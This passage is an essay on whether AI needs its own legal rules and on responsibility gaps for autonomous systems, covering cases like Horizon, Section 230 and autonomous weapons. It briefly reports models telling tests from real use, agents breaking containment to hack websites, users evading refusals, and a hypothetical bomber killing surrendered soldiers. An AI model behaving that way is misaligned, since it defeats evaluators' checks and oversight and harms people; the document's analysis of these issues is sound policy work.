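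Dickinson and Frazier point out that the common law has long dealt with complex, inscrutable things, including medicines and aircraft. These examples fit the case for general law poorly, because lawsuits in both industries work alongside statutes written for the technology. In the United States, a company generally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new drug, and a new design of airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. Dickinson and Frazier also cite lifts, which spread all over the world even though public fear led to heavy regulation. They concede that neutral wording can become hard to apply as technology changes. The Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", and courts have still struggled to apply it to AI.

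Whether general law is enough depends largely on which mistakes do more harm. A bad statute can last for decades, while judges can correct their mistakes as new cases come in. This argument is persuasive for a harm like defamation, where the victim knows who is responsible and money can partly repair the damage. It is much less persuasive when the harm is irreversible, or spread so thinly that nobody sues. Dickinson and Frazier allow for such cases. For genuinely new, systemic risks, they would accept narrow statutes that expire unless renewed and that take effect only once the agency in charge has the expertise to enforce them. They doubt that American legislators have the patience to write such laws.

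### What the Post Office scandal shows

Evans (2024), in *The problem of AI ethics*, supports a similar conclusion with the British Post Office scandal. In the late 1990s the Post Office introduced Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu, to keep its branches' accounts. The system soon began to show cash shortfalls, and the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran the branches, most of them small shopkeepers, for theft. Close to a thousand were convicted over the next 15 years, and at least four people killed themselves. Some people at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that bugs in the software could produce false shortfalls, but their staff testified that the system worked.

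Horizon used the technology of the 1970s, and Evans, a technology analyst, observes that nobody responded to its failures by calling for "Database Ethics" or a regulator for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. He blames the two institutions, which refused to admit the bugs, and the courts, which did not test the evidence properly. AI will also go wrong in many unrelated ways, in mortgage decisions, school marking and drug discovery, and each needs different expertise. Cars raise similarly varied problems, and nobody expects one law or one department to deal with car safety, congestion charges, teenage drunk drivers and the security of oil supplies.

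The Horizon case is a good argument against AI-specific norms, because the system did most of what people fear from AI without any machine learning. But it does not show that existing law is enough, since general law was in force throughout and courts applying it convicted innocent people.

When the Post Office began installing Horizon, English law had a special rule for computers. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and courts then presumed that any machine had been working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it had not. A shopkeeper therefore had to find signs of a fault in a system that only Fujitsu and the Post Office could inspect. The old section was clumsy and fairly easy to satisfy, so keeping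 it might not have saved anyone, but it gave defendants more protection than the technology-neutral rule did. Appeals went so slowly that in 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash hundreds of the convictions at once.

A better rule would make prosecutors disclose the software's known faults and prove that it was reliable whenever a conviction depends on it. This rule is not specific to AI, because the reason for it applies equally to an old accounting system and to a neural network. But it still has to be written, and people often say that existing law is enough when they have shown only that the missing law need not mention AI.

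The comparison with cars has a similar limit. No single statute covers everything about cars, but seat-belt laws and driving tests are still rules made for cars. Evans mentions that it took 75 years to put seat belts in cars.

### AI as a normal technology

Whether general norms are enough also depends on what AI becomes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for expecting continuity with earlier technologies. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word does not mean trivial. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent (far more capable than any human).

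Their framework has four stages. Researchers improve the underlying methods, companies turn these into products, early users try them, and finally organisations rearrange their work around them. The last stage takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. It took about 40 years to work out that electric power can go wherever a machine needs it, and to reorganise factories, training and labour law accordingly. If AI spreads at that pace, institutions will have time to adapt their existing norms.

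In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic half of the thesis, since American unemployment was still below 5 per cent and economic growth was about average. But Thompson thought AI's dangers were abnormal, because AI develops abilities that even its developers did not expect. On this view, governments may have to stop companies from releasing some models.

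In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens those not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. Restricting the release of models has at least two of them, and they doubt that it would work. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and rival states can match the leading models within months. They would rather governments invested in resilience by strengthening society's defences against attacks from any source.

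The three marks in this reply apply to any powerful technology, so they could count against a ban on a chemical as easily as against a ban on a model. They also allow some rules about AI. Kapoor and Narayanan regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure, and think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also concede that an attacker does not have to wait for a company to retrain its staff and redesign its offices. The slow spread of AI through the economy therefore does not protect against misuse, and the argument about misuse depends entirely on whether defenders gain as much from a new capability as attackers do.

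Narayanan defended the framework again in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. Narayanan's team had tested models released over about two years by three leading companies. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes doing a task correctly every time and recognising one's own failures, rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concluded that for now an agent can have two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes tasks. However, Narayanan said the thesis holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

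Part of Narayanan's keynote was soon out of date. He said that language models seemed nowhere close to "Eureka moments", the surprising connections behind great discoveries. By September 2026, the computer scientist Aaronson was writing in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* about AI that solved Millennium Problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. He recalled that sceptics had once said they would panic if AI solved such problems or if AI agents broke out of containment to hack websites. Both had now happened. Mathematics fits Narayanan's prediction that AI would do best where a computer can check the answer, but it is hard to see how a system could solve such problems without finding connections that people had missed.

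Forecasters were generally too cautious about AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored predictions against 18 months of progress. People with the best record of predicting geopolitical events underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. By November, Croxton was reporting in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive in 2027.

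The economic part of the thesis has held up better. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, discusses a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, on how much AI research has sped up at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings but has grown less comfortable with that position, and thinks computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the speed-up. Tadepalli also notes that the report is evidence about AI research only. A system that outdoes the best AI researchers might still lack the data it needs to master other fields. Narayanan makes a related point about medicine, where clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years no matter how clever the drug's inventor is. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions that people often conflate: that AI will soon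 automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world shortly afterwards. The events of 2026 support the first much more than the third.

Employment law and professional rules therefore probably have time to adapt. Rules about what a model could help a criminal do have much less time, because that danger grows with the model's abilities, even if offices have not yet reorganised.

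### Exemptions for AI

If AI is treated as a special case that needs extra duties, its makers can use the same reasoning to argue for exemptions. The best-known precedent is Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's post as a newspaper would be, partly because it moderated its message boards. That made it legally safer for a service to remove nothing. Congress reversed the result in 1996 by barring courts from treating a service as the publisher of what its users write. A federal appeals court then decided that this protection applies even after a service has been told that a post is defamatory, although a bookshop that kept selling a defamatory book after such a warning could be liable.

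The case for the exception was good. Small forums could not have survived a lawsuit over every bad post, and websites, unlike newspapers, can publish thousands of submissions an hour that no editor has read. But Congress set no expiry date, and 30 years later the immunity protects some of the richest companies in the world. Dickinson and Frazier's warning that early statutes can outlast their reasons applies to immunities too, and so does their remedy. AI developers who want similar protection have a weaker claim to it, because a chatbot composes its answers rather than just passing on what someone else wrote.

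Since 2025 some American politicians have tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal them. In October 2026 Politico published a bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress that would override some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Meanwhile, state laws have gone ahead. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November that New York had opened registration for large developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

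Supporters of federal override reasonably argue that because developers offer one model to the whole country, the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone, and that a small company would struggle to follow 50 different statutes. The House moratorium also spared general state laws that treated AI like comparable systems, so it would have made every state rely on general law for AI. That would be harmless if general law is enough, but otherwise people in all 50 states would have lived with the gaps for ten years.

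Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a different exemption, a narrow waiver from competition law so that AI companies can discuss safety. Competition law forbids rival companies to agree to hold back their products. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that does not, which is a reason to let them pause together. However, rival chemical companies could make the same argument about a dangerous solvent, and an agreement to delay a product can also keep prices up. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators, which would work equally well for chemical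 companies.

Utah has relaxed a rule that usually reserves prescribing for licensed people. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a trial in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Patients who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment could benefit, and the risks of an acne cream are fairly small.

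Unlike Section 230, this exemption replaces the duty it removes. A state could offer much the same terms to pharmacists, so the reason for allowing someone other than a doctor to prescribe an acne cream is not specific to AI. The schedule of checks suits software better than people, though. A regulator can learn little about one pharmacist from five hundred good prescriptions by another, but five hundred by a model are evidence about every copy of it. That evidence weakens as soon as the company changes the model, so a regulator that grants such an exemption also has to decide when to restart the count.

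## Why might AI need rules of its own, and what must such a rule show?

People who defend general law mostly accept that it works best when a victim can sue and money can repair the damage. The strongest case for AI-specific norms begins with harms that do not meet those conditions. Compensation cannot help people who have died in an epidemic, for example. Liability restrains a company by making it pay for the damage it does, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer worth $50 million would go bankrupt over a $50 million accident or a $5 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more on preventing the larger accident.

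Smaller harms may also be hard to resolve through lawsuits. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, describes liability for harm from general-purpose AI as unsettled. An injury can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility may also be spread among the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application, and the user.

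These are good reasons to prevent some harms in advance, but they do not by themselves justify a norm specific to AI. A burst dam can cause more deaths than its owner could ever compensate for, and governments already inspect dams before they burst. An advocate of separate preventive rules for AI has to explain why the existing inspectors and their methods would be inadequate.

### What existing regulators miss

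*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) has probably influenced policy more than any other explanation of why AI might need rules of its own. Its 24 authors, who came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, focused on the most capable general-purpose models. They thought rules for individual sectors were valuable but would leave some of the worst risks uncovered. Health and financial regulators can tell hospitals and banks how to use a model, but neither supervises a criminal who uses the same model at home.

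They described three problems that make these models hard to regulate:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do, and users go on finding new abilities after its release. For example, people discovered that simply asking a language model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems.
- **Deployment safety.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but determined users find ways around the refusals.
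- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model is expensive, but running a copy is cheap. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted it on several public websites.

The problems make one another worse. A developer cannot guard against an ability it does not know about, and by the time somebody discovers the ability, people no regulator can reach may have copies of the model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted oversight to start while a model was still in development. They proposed safety standards, duties to report to regulators, powers to inspect and penalise companies, and possibly licences. Their precedents included American rules that require experimental aircraft to have a special certificate before they are tested, and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens to register and accept inspections.

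In 2023 this was mostly a warning about the future. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that existing models did not yet appear to have such dangerous abilities, and that licensing them might be excessive. The evidence has since become stronger. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, also admitted that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them.

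Regulators also know much less about AI models than developers do. A food inspector can buy a pie and test it, but leading AI companies have internal models more capable than any they sell, and they disclose little about their training data. Training a comparable model would cost an outside scientist hundreds of millions of dollars.

Here too the comparison test removes part of the argument. Drug companies know more about their products than regulators do, and the law makes them hand over their trial results. An agency without computer scientists should hire some. A legislature could also give safety agencies a general power to inspect any product that might kill large numbers of people. The powers that Anderljung and colleagues proposed are familiar, as the precedents they cite show, but the thing the inspectors would have to examine may be special.

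### Does a combination of features need a new norm?

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, ask directly whether AI is special. They grant that in many ways it is not, since injustice, accidents and unintended consequences also occur with older technologies. But they think AI makes it unusually hard to align a technology with human values, for these reasons:

- **Opacity.** It can be hard to say why a trained model made a particular recommendation.
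- **Freedom in decisions.** A model learns its own way of getting from a situation to an action, and the result sometimes surprises its designers.
- **Agential properties.** People often understand a system's behaviour best by treating it as an agent with goals.
- **Richer values.** Designers can build more values into AI than into a simple artefact. We can ask whether the design of an ordinary car showed compassion for pedestrians. With an AI system, we can ask whether the system itself would act compassionately across many different situations.

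They summarise what is new as "the combination of intelligence and autonomy".

The list distinguishes AI from hammers and pencils, the simple artefacts used for comparison, but does much less to distinguish it from people. A newly hired nurse also has thoughts nobody can inspect, makes her own decisions, pursues goals and can be more or less compassionate. Hospitals already have norms for nurses. Maner made a similar mistake when he compared computers only with other machines. Frank and Klincewicz, who summarise this list, say that anyone who calls something a special concern of AI ethics should first argue that it is one.

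A better argument starts from the model in the benefits office, which was about as obscure as the clerk and as uniform as the spreadsheet. But existing rules can often handle a combination if people apply them together. A tanker lorry is both a vehicle and a container of petrol, so its owner has to obey traffic law and fire regulations. But fire safety partly depends on keeping large amounts of fuel away from crowds, and a tanker can carry its fuel into a tunnel full of cars. European countries therefore have rules about which tunnels tankers may use. **A combination needs a new rule when one feature defeats the safeguard that people normally rely on for another.**

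Two common safeguards work less well for AI. An employer who cannot inspect a new employee's reasoning usually starts her on small tasks and watches, so that her early mistakes affect few people. Copying weakens this safeguard, because every copy of a model can make the same mistake on the same day. For mass-produced goods, the usual safeguard is to examine the design before sale, but engineers cannot examine a model's design the way they can examine a bridge's.

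Medicines are the hardest comparison for this argument. Every tablet of a drug is the same, doctors do not always know why it works, and the law therefore requires trials. But a trial tests a drug for a stated use. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain that a general-purpose model has no single task to test it on, and that its scores on standard tests are often a poor guide to how it performs in real work. A regulator can also take a drug off the market, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so passing a test is weaker evidence than it would be for a drug. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently during emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to.

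I think the argument from combination therefore succeeds for general-purpose models that people can download or steal. It is weak for a credit-scoring model, which has one task, a record of past loans to test it on, and an owner who can switch it off. Even where the argument succeeds, it rests on the ordinary principle that people should carefully check anything they cannot take back before they release it. That principle applies equally to an engineered virus, though the methods of checking may have to be specific to AI.

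### Three conditions for a special rule

A good general argument does not show that any particular rule is justified. Wang and colleagues think regulators should normally target what people use AI for and what results from it. They are wary of technical proxies, measurable properties such as the computing power used in training that a rule uses to stand for risk. They would allow rules based on these only if all of the following are true:

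1. Technology-neutral regulation is demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the special rule outweigh its harms.

They wrote these conditions for technical proxies, but the reasons behind them apply to any norm that singles out AI. With a small change, the conditions also apply to exemptions. A company seeking an exemption should have to show that the ordinary duty is unworkable for AI, that the burden is serious and comes from the technology itself, and that the public would gain more than it lost.

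**Neutral rules are impractical.** To meet this condition, an advocate has to show that even the best neutral rule fails. For example, if the worry is that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, companies that make DNA to order could screen every request for dangerous sequences, whether a person or a model designed them. Anderljung and colleagues recommended such screening as well as rules for models. The attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. But Wang and colleagues warn that AI might find ways to make a weapon from ingredients that nobody controls. The more likely that is, the less a government can rely on screening, and the stronger the case for a rule about the model itself.

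The EU's AI Act shows how a more technology-neutral approach can miss some AI systems. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 concentrated on particular uses of AI, such as those in education and policing. ChatGPT, which was not limited to a particular use, then spread quickly in late 2022. Legislators added duties for the makers of general-purpose models, although France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act was supposed to regulate applications rather than the technology. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, examined nine policy documents, including the Act, and concluded that this departure from neutrality made the Act more future-proof. Without it, the Act would have been badly out of date. That is persuasive about which systems the Act covers, but covering the right systems may do little to make them safer.

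**The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.** One of Wang and colleagues' examples is sexual deepfakes of real people. The harm is serious and well documented, but it is harder to attribute to AI because people could already fake such pictures with photo-editing software. They argue that AI produces the fakes immediately, cheaply and in large numbers, which makes them harder to find and remove. A rule specific to AI would require image generators to block such pictures, whereas a technology-neutral rule would punish anyone who made or shared one by any means. They acknowledge that existing filters have not been totally successful.

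Catastrophes create a conflict between this condition and the previous one. Neutral rules are least adequate when a harm is too terrible to wait for, but there is little evidence that a harm is plausible if it has never happened. Wang and colleagues themselves say that it is nearly impossible to put a precise probability on such events. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may be useless or harmful, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people unprotected.

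It is more sensible to let evidence about each step towards the harm meet the condition than to require a past catastrophe, because a rule that had to wait for a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it. Researchers can test whether a model gives a novice usable instructions, whether people can get around its safeguards, and whether a novice could buy the materials. If one of these steps looks very unlikely, the case for the rule is weaker, even if the outcome would be frightening.

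**A rule's benefits must exceed its harms.** Some American states and cities have banned certain uses of facial recognition. Supporters think preventing mass surveillance and wrongful arrests is worth losing some help with security. For rules about AI models, Anderljung and colleagues list possible harms including slower innovation, abuse of the new powers by governments, and companies moving to countries with looser rules. Dickinson adds that early rules can steer inventors towards less regulated work because it is legally easier, even if it is no more promising.

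### Crops and reactors

Wang and colleagues cite European law on genetically modified crops as an example of a rule that steered people badly. The law targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA technology, which can move genes between organisms. According to Wang and colleagues, seed producers responded by turning to mutagenesis. They treated plants with chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes, then kept the useful ones. The resulting crops can have the same commercial traits and may be just as risky or riskier. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such products "perverse innovations" because they obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

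The example is slightly oversimplified. Breeders had used mutagenesis for decades before the EU had any law on modified crops, and legislators exempted the older methods because of their long safety record. Still, the law could treat two plants with the same trait differently because of how breeders had made them.

This became harder to defend after 2012, when scientists described CRISPR, a tool that can make small, precise changes to a plant's own genes. In June 2026 the EU partly changed its approach, as the European Parliament announced in *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). The announcement, reproduced in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, describes a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetics. The law will treat a plant as conventional if it has only a few changes of a kind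 that conventional breeding could have produced. Plants with more extensive changes still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

The change is incomplete. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot use the easier route. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that there is still no equivalent for farm animals or microorganisms. The new rules will not apply until two years after they enter into force, at least 16 years after scientists described CRISPR.

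Nuclear safety rules are also written for a specific technology, but few people want to replace them with a general duty not to harm neighbours. They restrict access to nuclear materials and set detailed procedures for nuclear plants. Wang and colleagues explain this by the severity of the harm, since radioactive contamination can last for generations and a court cannot undo it.

Nuclear rules differ from the crop law not only in the severity of the hazard but also in applying directly to its source. An operator cannot run a reactor without using nuclear fuel and producing radioactive waste, so they cannot avoid the rules while keeping the hazard. The crop law applies to recombinant DNA, which is only one way of making a plant, and any danger comes from the plant. The evidence of danger was also clearer for nuclear technology, because everyone knew after 1945 what a nuclear chain reaction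 could do, whereas the crop law was a response to public concern about possible health risks. Nuclear rules are also easier to enforce because nuclear fuel is hard to obtain.

But nuclear rules can also do harm. If they make nuclear power too expensive, a utility may burn coal instead, and air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. A fair comparison of benefits and harms has to include what people will do instead.

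A rule for AI can resemble either precedent, depending on what it regulates. If it applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a developer may be able to build an equally dangerous model with less. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not count. A rule about what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, is closer to the nuclear rules, because a developer can escape it only by removing the danger. However, nobody can test a model before it exists, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to know before training whether the rules would apply to them. A regulator could use computing power to decide which developers must report their plans and test their models, then use the test results to decide what else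 they must do.

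## Does AI's autonomy leave no one responsible for harm?

Many arguments for AI-specific norms start from autonomy, a word that can suggest free will. Most current AI is autonomous only in the sense that it acts without step-by-step human direction. A robot vacuum cleaner has a little of this autonomy, and an AI agent that chooses and pays for someone's flights has more.

If a self-driving van crashes into a shop window while its owner is asleep, and no engineer wrote the instruction that caused the crash, it is less obvious whom to blame than if a person had been driving. Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap if someone ought to be answerable for the harm but no person meets the usual conditions for being answerable.

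### Matthias's lift

The term comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), whose argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The manual describes how the machine will behave. If it behaves that way, the operator answers for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer does.
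3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so no manual can describe its behaviour fully.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then foresee or control what it does in a particular case, so it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

A candle illustrates the second step. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

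Matthias illustrates the later steps with an office tower whose lifts learn where people are likely to be waiting. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the software should learn to keep idle lifts there, and to stop doing so afterwards. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Suppose it strands an executive on that floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will be short on average, but it could not have predicted this wait.

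The fourth step is the weakest. Matthias considers the objection that manufacturers can predict how often their lifts will fail, and rejects it because a failure rate does not guarantee that any particular lift will work. But a drug company also knows only how often a side effect occurs, and we still hold it responsible for deciding to sell the drug.

One of Matthias's own examples supports this. The designers of a program that looks for lung cancer made it very unlikely to miss a tumour, which also meant more false alarms. They could not know which healthy patients would get a false alarm, but they chose to accept the increase. If that was the right choice, they are blameless because they chose well, rather than because they had no control.

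The third step also needs adjusting for current AI, because a chatbot's underlying model usually stays fixed between updates. Its developer can therefore test the same model that the public will use, but much of the model's behaviour remains unforeseen.

### Sparrow's bomber

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the AI calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to try instead:

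- **The programmers.** They may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. It has also learned from experience, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commanding officer.** Officers answer for artillery shells that land off target, because they accept that risk when they order the gunners to fire. But this aircraft chooses its own targets, and the more it really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
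- **The machine.** Punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move us. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Requiring a human to approve every strike would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement because combat is becoming too fast for people and an enemy can attack the communication link between the weapon and its operator.

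The argument requires a much stronger kind of autonomy than acting without step-by-step direction. For Sparrow, fully autonomous agents act on ends they have in some sense chosen themselves, and that choice releases everyone else from responsibility. A drone that searches an area for tanks has not chosen to go to war. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were morally similar to other long-range weapons.

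An officer also has more control than the argument implies. Suppose she orders a drone to patrol a region and attack any legitimate target. She doesn't choose which lorry it bombs, but it bombs nothing unless she gives the order, so she controls whether people in the region face the risk. A man who fires into a crowd with his eyes shut doesn't control whom he hits either, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. This reply works best when the officer took a bad risk. If the army had tested the drone thoroughly and the mission was worth the danger, she may have done nothing wrong, even though the drone killed the surrendering soldiers.

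Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". That answers part of Sparrow's worry about fairness, since a general who volunteered has little reason to object afterwards. The general's position is a little like that of a minister who resigns over a department's mistake. The minister answers for the mistake, but people may not think the minister deserves blame.

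Sparrow's conclusion also has an internal difficulty. If it is wrong to deploy a weapon when nobody can be held responsible for what it does, then whoever deploys it does wrong, and we can blame that person at least for deploying it.

### Do gaps exist, and do they matter?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks when a responsibility gap would appear. He imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate its risks. The vehicle then injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what it would do, but she is plainly to blame for not having checked the risks. Autonomy does not excuse carelessness or malice, so a gap can appear only when everyone has taken proper care. Königs doesn't rule that out, but he thinks those who believe in gaps have yet to describe such a case clearly.

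This also weakens the common fear that companies will stop taking care if nobody can be responsible, because a careless company still faces blame, compensation claims and punishment. It remains unclear how much care is enough, and a new technology may have no settled standard. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) focus on that question in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They argue that harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of its designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that the real problem is to build machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable.

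Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, and describes responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises part of Tigard's reasoning. If we can trace the harm to a person, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then it is a mistake to demand someone to blame, as it would be after a lightning strike. This is a good answer to people who want someone to blame, but it is less help to an injured person who needs compensation.

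In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) challenge the standard for responsibility. Citing evidence from cognitive science, they argue that people have trouble knowing what they are doing and controlling it even without AI, though AI can make these problems worse. If responsibility required as much foresight as Matthias demands, people would not be responsible for many of their ordinary mistakes either.

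Even if responsibility gaps exist, Königs doubts that they matter much. He argues that an army can spare civilians or kill them whether or not anyone is responsible for its weapons. Sparrow claims that we owe our enemies the respect of having someone answer for their deaths, but Königs replies that a government could show respect in other ways, such as a monument or a minute's silence. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a gap is by definition something that should trouble us, but this is mainly a point about the word. A better objection is that Sparrow also thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were, which they could not learn from a monument.

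AI may sometimes make the reasons for a decision easier to find. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a defence-studies chapter from DKI APCSS, observes that fear, faulty memory and lack of time have always made soldiers' decisions opaque. An AI system can record what information it considered and which options it rejected, and investigators can use that record to hold a commander to account. The record helps only if it accurately reflects how the system reached its decision and the army lets outsiders see it.

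Danaher goes further and argues that we should welcome some gaps in responsibility. A doctor can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Whichever she chooses, she may feel that she has wronged the other, and no calculation will remove that feeling. She could persuade herself that the choice was easy, live with the burden, or pass the decision to someone else. A colleague would then bear the burden instead, but a machine would not suffer from it.

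Danaher claims only that this is sometimes a good reason to delegate, and admits that some systems would make tragic choices harder. In the hospital, though, there would be little gap in responsibility, because somebody has to choose the system and decide, for instance, whether it should take age into account. A committee that decides this in advance, with time to consult patients, may well do better than an exhausted doctor at night, but it is then responsible for the rule.

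### Blame and payment

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. Danaher describes a European Commission report on driverless vehicles that separates the possible gaps. After an accident, there may be nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to blame or nobody to pay. Before an accident, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody willing to take responsibility. Closing one of these gaps does not necessarily close the others.

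The law often makes someone pay for harm without blaming anyone. Under strict liability, a person or company has to pay for certain harms even if it took every reasonable precaution. The usual reasons are that it profits from the activity, can insure against accidents and is best able to reduce them. Manufacturers already face strict liability for many defective products, and the EU has extended its product liability rules to software.

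Balkin explains why lawyers might prefer strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to negligence for robots and AI. Anyone who introduces a new technology can foresee that it will eventually injure somebody, but not necessarily how or when, so a negligence claim may fail. He calls strict liability the traditional solution, but warns that it may discourage innovation and may not suit criminal law. The second warning matters more here because a criminal conviction normally expresses blame, and insurance cannot take its place.

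### Dogs, employees, children and companies

The comparison test has plenty of candidates here, because people and institutions have long dealt with things that act without step-by-step direction. Each of the usual comparisons covers a different part of the problem:

| Comparison | The part it covers | Where it stops fitting |
|---|---|---|
| A trained animal | It acts unpredictably and cannot deserve blame, so its keeper pays | Nobody designed the dog, and it cannot follow complicated instructions |
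| An employee | She uses her own judgement to pursue someone else's goals, and her employer pays for wrongs she does at work | She can also be at fault herself |
| A child | He makes real choices without being fully responsible for them | He will grow up, and nobody built him for sale |
| A company | It is not a human being, but it can be sued and fined | It owns money, and an AI system does not |
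| A project with many contributors | Each person did too little to deserve much blame | The problem arises without any autonomy |

The comparison with a dog is the best guide to compensation for harm done by AI. In many legal systems, the keeper of a dangerous animal has to pay for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. Courts can apply this rule without deciding whether the animal itself is responsible.

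An employee resembles an AI agent more closely, because both receive a goal and work out the steps. Employers are usually liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. But this rule normally requires the employee to have done something wrong, and software cannot be legally negligent. To apply it to an AI agent, courts would have to ask whether a person who acted as the agent did would have been negligent, which is a fairly small extension of the rule.

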